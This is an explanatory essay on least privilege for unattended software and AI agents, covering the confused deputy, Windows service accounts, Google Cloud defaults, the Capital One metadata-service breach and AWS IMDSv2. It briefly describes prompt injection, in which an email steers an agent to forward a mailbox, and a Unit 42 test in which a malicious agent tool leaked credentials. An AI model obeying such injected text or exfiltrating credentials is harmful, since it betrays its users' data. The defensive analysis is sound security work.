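# How permissions for automation systems were tightened after security incidents, and what this teaches about AI agents

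## Least privilege and the credentials that machines use

Least privilege is the computer security principle that a program or person should have only the permissions the job requires. It matters most for software that runs unattended, such as services that start with a server, scripts that copy files overnight and pipelines that build and release new versions of a program. No one is present to approve each step, so the software needs standing permission to act. Engineers have repeatedly given it more permissions than it needed, and have often removed the excess only after an intruder or an accident showed how much damage it allowed. Companies now give the same kinds of permissions to AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by operating other software.

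The usual wording of least privilege comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which says that every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Penetration exercises against many general-purpose systems had all succeeded, and nobody had a method for building a large system without flaws, so the paper gave eight design principles, including least privilege, to make flaws fewer and less serious. Least privilege assumes that some program will misbehave, and it limits the damage that program can do. It also shortens the investigation afterwards, because only the programs that held a misused privilege need checking.

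Two of the companion principles matter a good deal for automation. Under fail-safe defaults, an idea that Saltzer and Schroeder credit to E. Glaser in 1965, a system refuses every request unless a rule permits it. If an administrator forgets to permit something, a legitimate user is refused and complains, so the mistake is found quickly. In a system that permits whatever no rule forbids, a forgotten rule allows access that should have been refused, which "may go unnoticed in normal use". Separation of privilege, which R. Needham pointed out in 1973, requires two keys held by different people or programs, as with a bank's safe-deposit box, so that a single accident or deception is not enough to gain access.

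Saltzer and Schroeder presented these principles as warnings, not absolute rules. A design that violates one deserves closer review, but it may be fine. Applying least privilege also requires knowing what access a job needs, and that knowledge is often scarce.

A list of permissions also does not show everything its holder can do. Saltzer and Schroeder ask whether a user called O'Hara could access a file X. The list of people who may open X is not enough to answer this, since O'Hara may be able to edit the list or change who may edit it. The answer depends on O'Hara's authority. A credential holder's authority is everything they can cause to happen, whether or not anyone intended it.

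### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a small accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The accident shows how authority can go wrong without anyone breaking a rule. Hardy wrote about it some eleven years after it happened and said he had changed inessential details.

Tymshare kept a compiler, a build tool that turns source code into a runnable program, in a directory called SYSX. The engineers wanted to know which language features people used, so they made the compiler write these statistics to a file in SYSX named STAT. They gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in SYSX, including BILL, which held the company's billing information.

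The compiler also let users name a file to receive debugging output. One user learned the name of the billing file and supplied it. When the compiler tried to open that file for writing, the operating system allowed the request because the compiler's license covered SYSX, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

Neither the compiler nor the operating system was clearly at fault. The compiler let users choose where their output went, as it was meant to, and the operating system applied the license exactly as written. Hardy considers the obvious repairs and finds a problem with each. The compiler could refuse to write into other directories, but people had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse to write into SYSX, but that directory name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code, and someone with proper access to SYSX might want output in it. It could refuse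 to write to BILL, but SYSX contained other sensitive files, and the compiler would need changing whenever someone added another. His diagnosis is that the code was correct when written and became wrong when the engineers granted the license, because the new permission made an unchanged program unsafe.

The compiler acted with authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the license, and it could not indicate which one a particular write relied on. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy because it uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority.

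Least privilege would have partly prevented the loss. If the license had covered only STAT instead of the whole directory, the billing file would have survived. But a user could still have wiped out the statistics by typing the name of STAT, because a narrower permission limits the damage without removing the confusion.

Tymshare responded by adding a system call that let a program "switch hats", choosing one of its two authorities before each request. Some applications soon needed more than two, and things other than files also needed protection. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable tickets that identify a file and permit the holder to use it. The compiler would hold a ticket for STAT, and the user would give it a ticket for the debugging file. A user with no right to BILL would have no ticket for it to give. Hardy's employer built an operating system on this idea, so he was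 not a neutral judge, but the argument does not depend on his neutrality.

### How a program proves who it is

When a system receives a request, authentication establishes which identity it comes from, and authorization determines whether that identity may perform the requested action. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) stress in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that authentication is no substitute for authorization, since a valid token may still carry too little authority for a given request.

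A credential is whatever proves an identity. It may be a password, which is a secret string that the system compares with its own record, or a cryptographic key, typically a file on disk, whose holder can prove possession without sending the key itself. A token is a string that grants a set of permissions to whoever presents it. A role is a named set of cloud permissions that a program or person takes on temporarily. For programs that run on the cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS), AWS's *Security best practices in IAM* recommends roles over stored keys, because AWS then delivers temporary credentials to the machine and nobody has to distribute long-lived ones.

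A script that runs unattended cannot back up a password with a code from a phone, as a person can, so its secret usually has to be stored where the script can read it. An intruder on the same machine can generally read it too, so it is worth considering in advance what someone could do with a stolen copy.

A backup server might log in to a file server every night and copy everyone's home directories, using a key for SSH, the common protocol for logging in to another machine. If the administrator gave the key full rights and no limits, anyone who copies the key can log in from anywhere at any time and read, alter or delete every file on the file server until somebody notices and revokes it.

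Suppose the administrator changes only what the key permits. The manual for OpenSSH, OpenBSD's SSH software, describes an option that makes the server run one fixed command for a key, whatever command the client sends. The manual's example is a key that can only be used for remote backups. This option alone would still let a client use the file server as a relay to other machines, so the administrator also adds the "restrict" option to prevent that. Someone who steals the key can then no longer delete anything, but can still copy every home directory at any time, because the backup job needs that access.

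If the key keeps its full rights but expires at the end of the month, a thief has complete control until then and none afterwards. A shorter lifetime is better, but someone or something must issue each replacement, and a missed renewal stops the backups. If an automatic service issues a one-hour credential at 2:00, a copy stolen at 2:20 works for only forty minutes. The idea is old, and Saltzer and Schroeder already mention passwords with an expiry date or a maximum number of uses.

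The last option is to restrict only where the key can be used. OpenSSH can accept a key only from listed addresses, in this case the address of the backup server. Someone who steals the key then can't use it from elsewhere unless they also compromise the routers or name servers in between. The restriction does not stop an intruder who is already inside the backup server.

Tokens allow finer versions of the same limits. *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, 2025), the internet standards body's advice on a widely used token system, recommends restricting each token to particular actions on particular resources. It also recommends that each token work at only one server, or at a small set if one is not feasible, and that the sender prove knowledge of a separate secret, so that a thief cannot use the token alone.

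An intruder who controls the backup server at ten past two can still copy the home directories, even with every limit in place. Least privilege removes only the permissions a job does not need, so whoever takes over the job can use the rest.

### Build pipelines, cloud permissions and agents

Continuous integration (CI) is the automatic building and testing of code whenever someone changes it. On GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, a file called a workflow lists the jobs to run and the events that start them, and a machine called a runner carries out each job. Events other than code changes can also start a workflow. GitHub's documentation gives the example of one that labels each new issue, which is a bug report or request. CI jobs often hold credentials so that they can send finished programs to, for example, a public package registry or the company's servers. A CI system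 is therefore much like Hardy's compiler, a build tool with its own authority that works on material from other people.

Cloud identity and access management (cloud IAM) is the set of rules that determine which identity may do what in a cloud provider's systems. A rule typically allows or denies an identity certain actions on certain resources. AWS's *SEC03-BP02 Grant least privilege access* (2022) notes that every identity except the all-powerful root user starts with no permissions, so the platform follows the fail-safe default of 1975. Customers can undo that default with an entry as short as "s3:*", which grants every action in Amazon's S3 storage service. *Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026) counts 106 such actions.

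An AI agent is a language model that chooses and carries out a series of actions to reach a goal. It acts by calling tools, which are operations such as reading a file or deleting a database. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asks an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarize what happened and save the summary. The agent searches the mail, retrieves messages and writes a file, choosing each call as it goes.

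One of those emails might contain a sentence telling the reader to forward the whole mailbox to a stranger. Prompt injection occurs when an agent follows such text, found in the material it reads, as an instruction. Surapani and colleagues class this as a variant of the confused deputy, with the email's author borrowing the authority of the agent's user. The comparison is a good one, but the agent's case is worse because any text it reads may steer it, whereas Hardy's user could exploit only the slot for a file name. Agents can't simply be barred from following what they read, because, as Christodorescu and colleagues point out, they need to take some direction from outside text, such as the documentation of their tools, to do their work.

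### Why surplus permissions stay

Suppose a nightly backup fails because its account cannot read one user's directory. The log shows an error, and the quickest fix is to run the job with administrator rights. The next backup succeeds, and its output looks the same as it would with exactly the right permissions, so nobody has a reason to review the account's access until someone uses its stolen credentials.

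There is decent evidence that administrators behave like this. *Multiview* (Shen, Shan and Zhou, 2023) gave 20 participants five real cases in which a system had wrongly refused access. Without help, 44.0% of the participants' fixes were insecure. The study was small, and nine of the participants were graduate students, but *Multiview* also cites earlier research on real-world repairs in which 38.1% of cases introduced a security misconfiguration. In one forum thread about a refusal by the Apache web server, the most popular answer was to turn off its access control. The paper's explanation is close to the one given in 1975. Users report being refused access but rarely notice having too much, so excess access tends to surface only after an attacker has exploited it.

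Poor error messages are probably a bigger cause than carelessness. *How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?* (2017) argues that these messages give administrators too little information, leaving them to loosen one setting after another until the request goes through. The *Multiview* experiment fits this explanation, since the share of insecure fixes fell to 2.0% with a tool that showed the possible repairs and the consequences of each. The tool's designers ran the test, so the exact size of the drop deserves some caution.

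Excess permissions also build up when nothing has failed. AWS tells customers that they might start with broad permissions while they explore what a program needs, and reduce them later. This is reasonable when the customer doesn't yet know what the program needs, but the reduction is easy to put off because excess permissions don't interrupt the work as a missing one does. Yeboah-Duako and Datta, who found excess permissions in 47.7% of the 789 cloud applications they analyzed, describe developers using wildcards to get a program running sooner. They also note that when a provider splits a coarse permission into finer ones, old rules keep the coarse grant because rewriting them is tedious. Providers can also add excess permissions by mistake. In December 2021 AWS added the right to read stored files to a ready-made policy for its support service, which should have covered only descriptive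 data about those files.

Removing permissions from a working system carries risk. *Using Constraint Programming and Graph Representation Learning* (2022) presents a method for cutting unused cloud permissions without editing the existing policies, since edits could introduce errors. The method instead adds a second policy, and a request must satisfy both.

Usage records help administrators decide which permissions to remove. AWS shows customers when an identity last used its permissions, and can draft a narrower policy from the logs. But a log covers only what a job has done so far. The backup account may also have permission to write files back after a disk fails, which it might use once in five years. An administrator who trims the account to match the last three months of activity will remove that permission, and will discover the mistake only when someone needs a file restored.

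## Service accounts: Windows services and cloud defaults

A Windows service is a program that the operating system starts automatically, usually at boot, and keeps running whether or not anyone is logged in. Each service runs under an account that determines what it may do. An account that belongs to a program rather than a person is called a service account. Up to Windows 2000, the built-in choice was LocalSystem, the account Windows uses for its own work, which has nearly full control of the machine. An administrator who wanted a weaker account had to create an ordinary user account and manage its password. LocalSystem was easier to use because it needed no password and was rarely denied access.

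### Code Red and Blaster

Microsoft's web server, Internet Information Services (IIS), came with an add-on called idq.dll that handled website searches. On June 18, 2001, Microsoft (2001) announced that the add-on failed to check the size of some incoming web addresses. An oversized address could overwrite the program's memory, and a carefully built one made the server run the sender's instructions. The add-on ran as LocalSystem, so those instructions did too, and the sender could change web pages, reformat the hard drive or create new administrators.

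Default settings made this much worse. Windows 2000 Server installed IIS automatically, IIS installed the add-on, and attackers could exploit the flaw even if the search service was switched off. The add-on did check whether a requester was entitled to an administrative file, but the overflow happened before that check. Some administrators had followed Microsoft's security checklist and disabled the file types the add-on handled, but adding or removing any Windows component could silently enable them again.

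Code Red, a worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine), exploited the flaw a month later. *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)* (Moore and Shannon, 2001) reports 359,104 infected machines in less than 14 hours on July 19, with more than 2,000 new infections a minute at the peak. The count includes only machines seen probing unused addresses on research networks, so the true number was probably higher. *Code-Red* (Moore, Shannon and claffy) gives an estimated cost of more than $2.6 billion for the worm and its later strains.

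The worm did no significant damage to the machines themselves, which Moore and Shannon attribute to luck. It could have spread under a much weaker account than LocalSystem, because a worm needs only a flaw to exploit and permission to open network connections. LocalSystem added the power to erase or take over some 359,000 servers, but the worm's author didn't use it.

Blaster followed two years later. On July 16, 2003, Microsoft (2003) announced a flaw in RPCSS, the service that handles remote procedure calls, which let a program on one computer run functions on another. RPCSS was on by default in all versions of Windows. In the affected versions, an attacker who could connect to the service could run code as LocalSystem without an account. Firewalls usually blocked such connections from the internet, but companies normally allowed them within their own networks.

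A working exploit was public by July 26, and Blaster appeared on August 11. Unlike Code Red, which ran only in memory, Blaster installed itself so that it restarted after a reboot. Researchers monitoring unused internet addresses estimated more than 100,000 infections in the first week. TechSpot reported that Microsoft had found the worm on more than 16 million machines that connected to its update service after January 2004, and that about 8 million of them used its removal tool. Neither figure is a good total, because they cover different periods and a network monitor detects only machines whose probes reach it.

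Microsoft's patches for both flaws corrected the faulty input checks but left the services running as LocalSystem. Any further flaw in RPCSS would therefore be just as serious, and Microsoft was patching more of them by September 2003.

### How Microsoft reduced the accounts

Windows XP, released in October 2001, introduced two weaker built-in accounts, LocalService and NetworkService. Both have roughly an ordinary user's access to the machine, plus a few extra privileges that services need. NetworkService presents the computer's identity to other machines, while LocalService connects to them anonymously. Neither has a password to manage, so moving a service off LocalSystem created no extra work. Code Red can't have prompted the design, since XP came out only three months after the worm.

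The new accounts only helped services that were moved to them, and Microsoft moved the web server, IIS, first. In Windows Server 2003, IIS 6 ran website code as NetworkService by default, and Windows no longer installed IIS unless an administrator asked for it. An attacker who took over a website's code could still launch a worm and read the site's files, including any database passwords stored there, but now needed a second flaw to take over the whole machine.

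RPCSS was still running as LocalSystem when Blaster struck, nearly two years after the weaker accounts came out. Microsoft split the service in August 2004, in Service Pack 2 for Windows XP. The part that started programs on behalf of other users needed high privileges, so it became a separate service running as LocalSystem. The rest ran as NetworkService. The same update turned on the Windows firewall and made the RPC system refuse most anonymous callers from other machines. Those two changes probably did more against worms than the change of account, because they stopped the malicious message from arriving.

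Moving many services to the same two accounts created a new problem. Windows granted access to files by account, so a file that one NetworkService program needed was open to all the others. Windows Vista, released to businesses in November 2006, gave each service its own identity, derived from the service's name. An administrator can name that identity in a file's access list so that other services under the same account can't open the file.

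Vista also let a service declare which Windows privileges it needs, such as loading a driver or inspecting another program's memory. Windows removes the rest when the service starts. This helps most with services that must run as LocalSystem. But a service that declares nothing keeps all its account's privileges, and services that share a process get every privilege that any of them declares. A LocalSystem service that has lost most of its privileges can still write to many system files, which may be enough for an intruder to regain those privileges.

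The separation between services was also weaker than it looked. In 2008 the security researcher Cesar Cerrudo showed that code running as NetworkService could often gain LocalSystem privileges. On Windows Server 2003, both website code and RPCSS ran as NetworkService, so code in a hijacked website could access RPCSS and take a LocalSystem token that RPCSS was holding for one of its callers. Microsoft released a fix in April 2009.

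None of this helped services that had to log in to other machines under their own names, such as a database spread over several servers. Companies gave these services ordinary network accounts with passwords that administrators set by hand. The passwords often stayed the same for years, because changing one meant updating every server that used it. Windows Server 2008 R2, released in 2009, introduced managed service accounts, whose long random passwords Windows changes automatically, every 30 days by default. Windows Server 2012 added managed accounts that several servers could share.

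Nobody knows a managed account's password, so nobody can reuse it or paste it into a script, and the password is regularly replaced, so a stolen copy soon stops working. An intruder who fully controls one of the servers using the account can still act as the account and obtain each new password. Replacing the password also doesn't limit the account's permissions, so a company can still make a managed account an administrator of its entire network.

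Microsoft left one old default in place. A new service still runs as LocalSystem if the program that registers it doesn't name an account. Customers got reduced privileges for Windows' own services by upgrading, but every other software vendor had to choose a less privileged account for its services.

### The Editor role in Google Cloud

Google Cloud customers keep their virtual machines, storage and other resources in projects. When a customer first turned on Compute Engine, the virtual machine service, Google created a default service account in the project and gave it the Editor role, which allows an account to read and modify all the project's resources. A new machine used this account unless the customer chose another. Google Cloud describes the Editor grant as a convenience that its services do not need, since they reach a customer's resources through separate Google-managed accounts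 called service agents.

Any program on a virtual machine can get the account's credentials by requesting a short-lived token from the metadata service. An intruder who can run a command on the machine can do the same, and can request a new token when the old one expires.

In practice, a second setting, called access scopes, usually limited the damage. Scopes restrict which services a machine's token can be used for, and the default scopes allow only reading from storage. Datadog Security Labs' *Exploring Google Cloud Default Service Accounts* (2024) explains that an intruder can still read every storage bucket in the project and download all its container images, which are packaged applications that often contain passwords and keys. If the customer chose the unrestricted scope when creating the machine, the intruder can do everything Editor allows.

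Datadog checked thousands of its customers' machines in September and October 2024. More than a third used the default account. Of all the machines, 20% had the default scopes and 13% had the unrestricted scope, which Datadog Security Labs considers equivalent to making the machine an administrator of the project.

The default account was even more common on Google Kubernetes Engine, which runs many applications on a shared group of machines called a cluster. It was used by 46% of clusters. Each machine typically runs dozens of applications, and by default each application can request the machine's credentials. Datadog Security Labs set up a cluster with default settings, installed a deliberately vulnerable web application and used the flaw to get the machine's token. Google's Workload Identity Federation feature gives applications a token with no permissions instead of the machine's own.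 Among clusters where the feature is not always on, 28% had not enabled it.

In *Introducing stronger default Org Policies for our customers*, De Burgh and Kapoor (2024) announced that Google would start new organizations with a set of restrictions, one of which stops default accounts from receiving the Editor role automatically. According to Google Cloud, the restrictions apply to every organization created on or after May 3, 2024, and to some created between February and April. A default account in a new organization has no access until someone grants it a role. The restrictions also block the creation of downloadable service account keys, which never expire by default and so carry much the same risk as the old Windows passwords that nobody changed.

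Existing organizations kept the old behavior. De Burgh and Kapoor don't give a reason, but Google probably wanted to avoid breaking its customers' programs. Tenable's *1.5 Ensure That Service Account Has No Admin Privileges* warns that taking Editor away from a service account may break whatever relies on it. In a new organization, nothing relies on Editor yet, so a missing permission causes an error while a developer is still building the program. In an existing one, the same error could stop a company's billing system, and usage logs can miss rarely needed permissions, as with the backup account.

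The reasoning is sound, but the cleanup falls to the customers whose accounts have accumulated the most access. Turning on the restriction in an old organization affects only default accounts created afterwards. An administrator must still find the existing accounts, work out what each one needs and replace its Editor role. In the Datadog data, collected months after the change, the default account lacked a privileged role in only 31% of projects.

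In new organizations, a developer whose program is refused access can still grant the default account Editor by hand, the same quick fix as for the failed backup. Google Cloud's *Restrict IAM service account usage* describes a stricter rule that blocks Editor on default accounts even when a person tries to grant it. New organizations don't start with this rule, so an administrator has to know about it and turn it on.

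### The service agent behind Vertex AI

The 2024 change applied to default service accounts, not to the service agents that Google's own services use. In March 2026, researchers at Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that one of these service agents also had too much access. Their report, *Double Agents*, examined Vertex AI Agent Engine, a Google service that hosts customers' AI agents.

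The researchers built an agent with a malicious tool and deployed it in their own project. Whenever someone called the agent, the tool requested credentials from the metadata service and returned them in the agent's reply. The credentials belonged to the service agent that Google had attached to the deployment, and they let the researchers read every storage bucket in the project. An intruder on a virtual machine with Google's default account and scopes gets the same read access.

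The credentials also worked inside Google's own systems. Unit 42 downloaded private container images that form the core of the hosting service, and listed others it had not known about. An ordinary customer account could not open the repositories that held these images. The researchers also found internal files naming a restricted Google storage bucket, but were denied access when they tried to open it.

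The researchers wrote the malicious tool themselves and did not break into anyone's agent. A real attacker would first need to get code into the agent, perhaps by publishing a ready-made agent that a company then deploys. Someone who can deploy agents in a project may already have access to much of its storage. The access to Google's private images is harder to justify, because no customer's code had any use for it.

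According to Unit 42, Google responded mostly by explaining the risk and offering an alternative. It revised its documentation to state which accounts Vertex AI uses, and recommended that customers replace the service agent with their own account, with only the permissions their AI agent needs. Google also changed the deployment process, so the published attack code may no longer work as written. The most alarming possibility was that an attacker could tamper with the images other customers run, but Google said that separate controls prevent the service agent from altering them.

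Following the recommendation limits what a stolen token can do, but malicious code in the agent may still be able to obtain one, and the customer has to work out which permissions the agent needs. Unit 42 also found that the token's scopes were broader than necessary. They covered Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive, and customers could not edit them. The service agent had no permission to use those services by default, so the researchers could not read anyone's mail. If someone had later granted that permission, the scopes would not have prevented access.

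## Cloud roles: the Capital One breach of 2019

In March 2019 an intruder copied data on about 106 million people from Capital One, a large US bank that kept its files on AWS. The intruder got a machine's credentials from AWS's metadata service and used them to read the bank's storage. Security researchers at Unit 42 later used a similar route into Vertex AI.

As on Google Cloud, any program on an AWS virtual machine can request temporary credentials from the metadata service. On AWS, these credentials are for the role that the customer has attached to the machine. The service is available at a fixed address, 169.254.169.254, that only software on the machine can reach. AWS built it so that customers would not have to put a key on each machine. Keyless authentication applies much the same idea to build pipelines.

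### The intrusion

The firmest evidence comes from *Complaint for Violation of 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(2)* (Martini, 2019), which an FBI agent filed in federal court on July 29. On July 17, a stranger had emailed Capital One about a file on GitHub that seemed to contain its data. The file, dated April 21, listed three commands and more than 700 buckets, the containers Amazon's S3 service stores files in. The first command obtained credentials for a role whose name ended in "WAF-Role". The second used that role to list the bank's buckets, and the third copied files from the buckets the role could read. Capital One tried the commands and confirmed that they worked.

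A WAF, or web application firewall, is a program that filters out malicious requests before they reach a website. According to Martini, a mistake in the firewall's configuration let commands from outside run on a server. The bank's logs recorded someone using the role to list buckets and copy files on March 22, and to list buckets again on April 21. The requests came through anonymity services.

Martini's account of the intrusion does not explain how the first command obtained the credentials or mention the metadata service. Krebs on Security, a news site run by the journalist Brian Krebs, reported that the intruder tricked the firewall, an open-source program called ModSecurity, into relaying requests to the metadata service. The site cited a source with direct knowledge of the investigation. In this technique, known as server-side request forgery (SSRF), an outsider gets a server to send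 a request that the outsider could not send directly.

*A Case Study of the Capital One Data Breach*, by Neto, Madnick and colleagues, reconstructs the attack step by step from the complaint, Krebs's reporting and a security company's blog post. In their version, the firewall relayed a request to the metadata address and passed back the role's temporary keys. The intruder then used AWS's ordinary list and copy commands to take nearly 30 gigabytes. This is very likely right, and Amazon has also said it believes the intruder used SSRF. But the reconstruction adds no new evidence, and it overstates the intruder's access. Neto and colleagues compare the stolen keys to root access and say the copy command opened more than 700 buckets. Martini says only that the intruder listed that many and copied from some.

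Martini estimated that the stolen data included tens of millions of applications, with about 120,000 Social Security numbers and 77,000 bank account numbers. On the day of the complaint, Capital One said the breach affected about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2021) alleges that the accused, whom Martini had identified as a former engineer at the cloud company, scanned for AWS customers with misconfigured firewalls and stole data from more than 30 organizations. If the allegation is true, many other customers had made a similar mistake.

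The bank's regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), fined it $80 million in August 2020. The OCC's *Consent Order* (2020) describes some of the bank's wider problems but does not mention the role or the metadata service. The OCC found that Capital One had not properly assessed the risks before moving to the cloud around 2015, that its network controls and protections against data loss were inadequate, and that its internal audit team had missed numerous weaknesses. Capital One neither admitted nor denied these findings.

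### An easy credential and a broad role

The credentials were too easy to obtain because the metadata service accepted any request that came from the machine itself, including requests relayed by the firewall. The firewall was a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler, because it used its own position on the network to act for an outsider who lacked that position.

The role also had too many permissions. Krebs's source said it could list and read the files in any bucket, but a firewall has no obvious need to read credit card applications. Martini's account also suggests the role didn't need this access, since it did not normally list buckets, and the logs from January 1 to July 20 showed it opening one of the stolen files only once, during the theft. Encryption gave limited protection because, according to Capital One, the intruder's access also made it possible to decrypt data. The role probably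 had permission to use the decryption keys.

Either repair would probably have prevented most of the loss. The stolen credentials would have given access to little of value if the role had been narrower, and the intruder might never have obtained them if the metadata service had been better protected.

The credentials were short-lived, but this helped little because the intruder could keep requesting new ones. They also worked from anywhere on the internet. AWS customers can now restrict a role to requests from their own network, much as OpenSSH can restrict a key to listed addresses. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) reports that 55% of organizations had some restriction of this general kind, based on the network or account involved, up from 40% in 2025.

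### Amazon and its critics

Amazon blamed Capital One's configuration, telling Krebs on Security that the cause was a misconfigured firewall and not the underlying infrastructure. It also listed services that could have helped, including one that finds roles with more permissions than they need. In an August 2019 letter to Senator Ron Wyden, quoted in CRN's *Senators Urge FTC Probe On ‘Defective’ AWS Cloud Services*, AWS's security chief, Stephen Schmidt, wrote that Capital One's permissions were "likely broader than intended" and that SSRF was "not the primary factor". He argued that once past the firewall, the intruder could have reached the data in other ways.

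Evan Johnson, a security manager at the internet company Cloudflare, thought AWS's design was also at fault. He wrote that SSRF was common, well known and hard to prevent, and that AWS had no built-in protection against it. He suggested requiring extra identifying information in each request to the metadata service, as Google did, though he accepted that this could break a lot of existing software.

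Wyden and Senator Elizabeth Warren also wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, asking it to investigate Amazon. According to CRN, they argued that Google had protected its customers from the weakness since 2013 and Microsoft since 2017, and that Amazon had probably known of it since a researcher demonstrated it in 2014. AWS called the letter baseless and an attempt to get publicity.

Amazon was right about the role, because Capital One chose the role's permissions and a better metadata service would not have made them sensible. Amazon's defense of the metadata service is less convincing. If the same firewall mistake exposed data at dozens of companies, asking Amazon for a second barrier was reasonable. Amazon released such a barrier less than four months after the arrest.

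However, the comparison with Google is weaker than the senators made it sound. Google requires a particular header, a labeled line sent with a web request. An attacker who controls only the address of a forged request cannot add it. But many web application firewalls pass on every header they receive, so Capital One's intruder might have been able to include the one Google requires.

### Version 2 of the metadata service

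AWS released version 2 of the instance metadata service for EC2, its virtual machine service, on November 19, 2019, according to *Announcing Updates to Amazon EC2 Instance Metadata Service* (2019). Under version 1, a program could fetch the role's credentials with an ordinary GET request, the kind a browser sends to load a page. Version 2 requires the program to start a session first, according to AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities*.

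1. The program sends a PUT request to the metadata service and states how long the session should last, up to six hours. PUT is a method for storing data, and websites seldom use it.
2. The service refuses if the request has an X-Forwarded-For header, which many proxies add to record the original sender's address. Otherwise it returns a session token, a secret string that works only on that machine.
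3. The program sends a GET request for the role's credentials and includes the session token in a header. The service returns the credentials if the token is valid.

An attacker must therefore make the server send a PUT request, then copy the token from the reply into a header of another request. Many SSRF flaws let an attacker choose only the address of a GET request, which is no longer enough.

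The hop limit deals with a different mistake, which is misconfiguring the machine as a router. Every packet on a network carries a counter that each forwarding device reduces by one. A device that reduces the counter to zero discards the packet. Most packets start with a much higher number, such as 64, but the reply containing the session token starts at 1. A program on the machine receives the reply normally, but a machine acting as a router discards it instead of forwarding it to the attacker's computer.

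The hop limit does not protect against a misconfigured proxy, because the proxy receives the token on the machine and sends it out in a new packet. Containers also complicate the limit because their traffic may need an extra hop. For this reason, the default limit on Amazon Linux 2023 is 2, according to AWS's *IMDSv2*. The higher limit lets containers use the metadata service, including any that an attacker has taken over.

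A critique published on dotat.at soon after the launch identified a larger gap. Proxies and firewalls are generally supposed to forward every kind of request, including PUT, so a misconfigured one could relay the requests for a session token and then for the credentials. The check for X-Forwarded-For would not help if the proxy left that header out, as many firewalls do. On this view, the mistake that exposed Capital One could still expose a customer using version 2.

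AWS had studied misconfigured firewalls and said the vast majority of those it studied did not let PUT requests through, but it published no figures. The objection is correct that a misconfigured firewall can forward PUT requests, though AWS is probably right that most do not. No public evidence shows whether Capital One's firewall would have done so. Even the critique on dotat.at concluded that AWS's protection was now about equal to Google's and Microsoft's.

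Version 2 also does not stop malicious code already running on the machine, since that code can send both requests itself. Datadog describes recent malware, hidden in software packages, that collects credentials from the metadata service after a company installs the packages.

### From option to default

AWS left version 1 switched on, calling it "fully secure". Version 2 therefore gave almost no protection at first, because an attacker could still send the old GET request. To be protected, customers had to require version 2 on each machine, which turned version 1 off there. AWS provided a count of version 1 requests so that customers could check whether any software still depended on it.

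The defaults changed slowly. In late 2022, AWS let customers build the requirement into a machine image, the template for new machines, and it later built the requirement into its Amazon Linux 2023 image. From November 2023, AWS applied the requirement to machines that customers launched through the quick-start menu in its web console. In March 2024, it added a setting that made version 2 the default for all new machines in an account (AWS, 2024). Customers had to turn this on separately for each region, and it did not affect existing machines. In February 2026, AWS added a stricter setting, also opt-in, that blocks the launch of any machine that doesn't require version 2.

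The monitoring company Datadog has published adoption figures from its own customers' machines since 2022.

| Year | Share of all machines requiring version 2 | Average share within each organization |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7% | not given |
| 2023 | 21% | 25% |
| 2024 | 32% | 47% |
| 2025 | about half | not given |

Datadog's *State of AWS Security* (2022) covered just over 600 organizations, and later editions covered thousands. The 21% comes from Datadog's *From detection to enforcement*. The other 2023 figure and both 2024 figures come from Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2024). In the right-hand column, a company with ten machines counts as much as one with ten thousand. The higher figures in that column suggest that organizations with many machines were further behind. Tafani-Dereeper (2025), in *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study*, reports that "one in two"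 machines required version 2, which is too rounded for a precise comparison with 2024. Datadog's 2026 edition has no figure.

The upward trend is clear despite these differences, and new machines account for much of it. In the 2024 data, 42% of machines launched in the previous two weeks required version 2, compared with 10% of those more than a year old. Google's change to its default accounts also had less effect on existing systems than on new ones.

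Compatibility explains only part of the delay. Datadog found that 70% of machines had used nothing but version 2 for two weeks, although only 32% required it. Owners could probably have turned off version 1 on most of the other machines in that 70% without breaking anything, though two weeks of data might miss a script that runs once a month.

### Narrowing a role from its logs

Version 2 makes a role's credentials harder to steal but does not change the role's permissions. To narrow them, an administrator can compare what the role is allowed to do with what it has done. Cloud providers keep audit logs that show which identity made each request and which action it requested. AWS's IAM Access Analyzer and Google's Policy Intelligence use such records to suggest narrower permissions. Tafani-Dereeper also recommends iamlive, which can identify the permissions a program needs during development.

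Suppose a firewall's role can list all the buckets in an account, and can read and write files in any of its 700 buckets. Over 90 days, the log records three facts:

- The role read a file from a bucket called waf-config once an hour, or 2,160 times.
- It wrote a file to a bucket called waf-logs every five minutes, or 25,920 times.
- It never listed the buckets or touched the other 698.

The tool drafts a policy that allows only reading from waf-config and writing to waf-logs. If an intruder tries the three commands from the Capital One file, the first still produces credentials. The second fails because the role can't list buckets, and the third can copy only the firewall's own settings. Removing only the permission to list buckets would have achieved much less, since the intruder could still have copied files from any bucket whose name they knew or guessed.

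The result depends on what the log records. AWS's audit log includes reads and writes of individual files only if the customer turns on that logging. Without those entries, a tool may be able to determine that the role uses S3 but not which buckets it needs, so a person has to fill in the bucket names.

A log can also include an attacker's requests. Capital One's intruder listed buckets and copied files on March 22, four months before the bank noticed. If an administrator had generated a policy in April from the previous 90 days of logs, the tool would have treated those requests as normal use and kept the permissions that allowed them. Someone has to review the draft policy for access that doesn't fit the role's purpose, such as a firewall reading credit card applications.

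The opposite error is removing a permission the job needs only rarely, such as the backup account's right to restore files. A longer log reduces this risk for software that repeats the same work. It helps less with an AI agent, whose next task may need permissions that none of its earlier tasks used.

Administrators also need to consider what a permission makes possible, since a few that seem harmless lead to much greater authority. Tafani-Dereeper cites a ready-made AWS policy for buying software on Amazon's marketplace. Someone who holds it can start a virtual machine, attach a powerful role to it and gain full control of the account. Comparing permissions with the logs would not flag this policy if a role used it every week for purchases.

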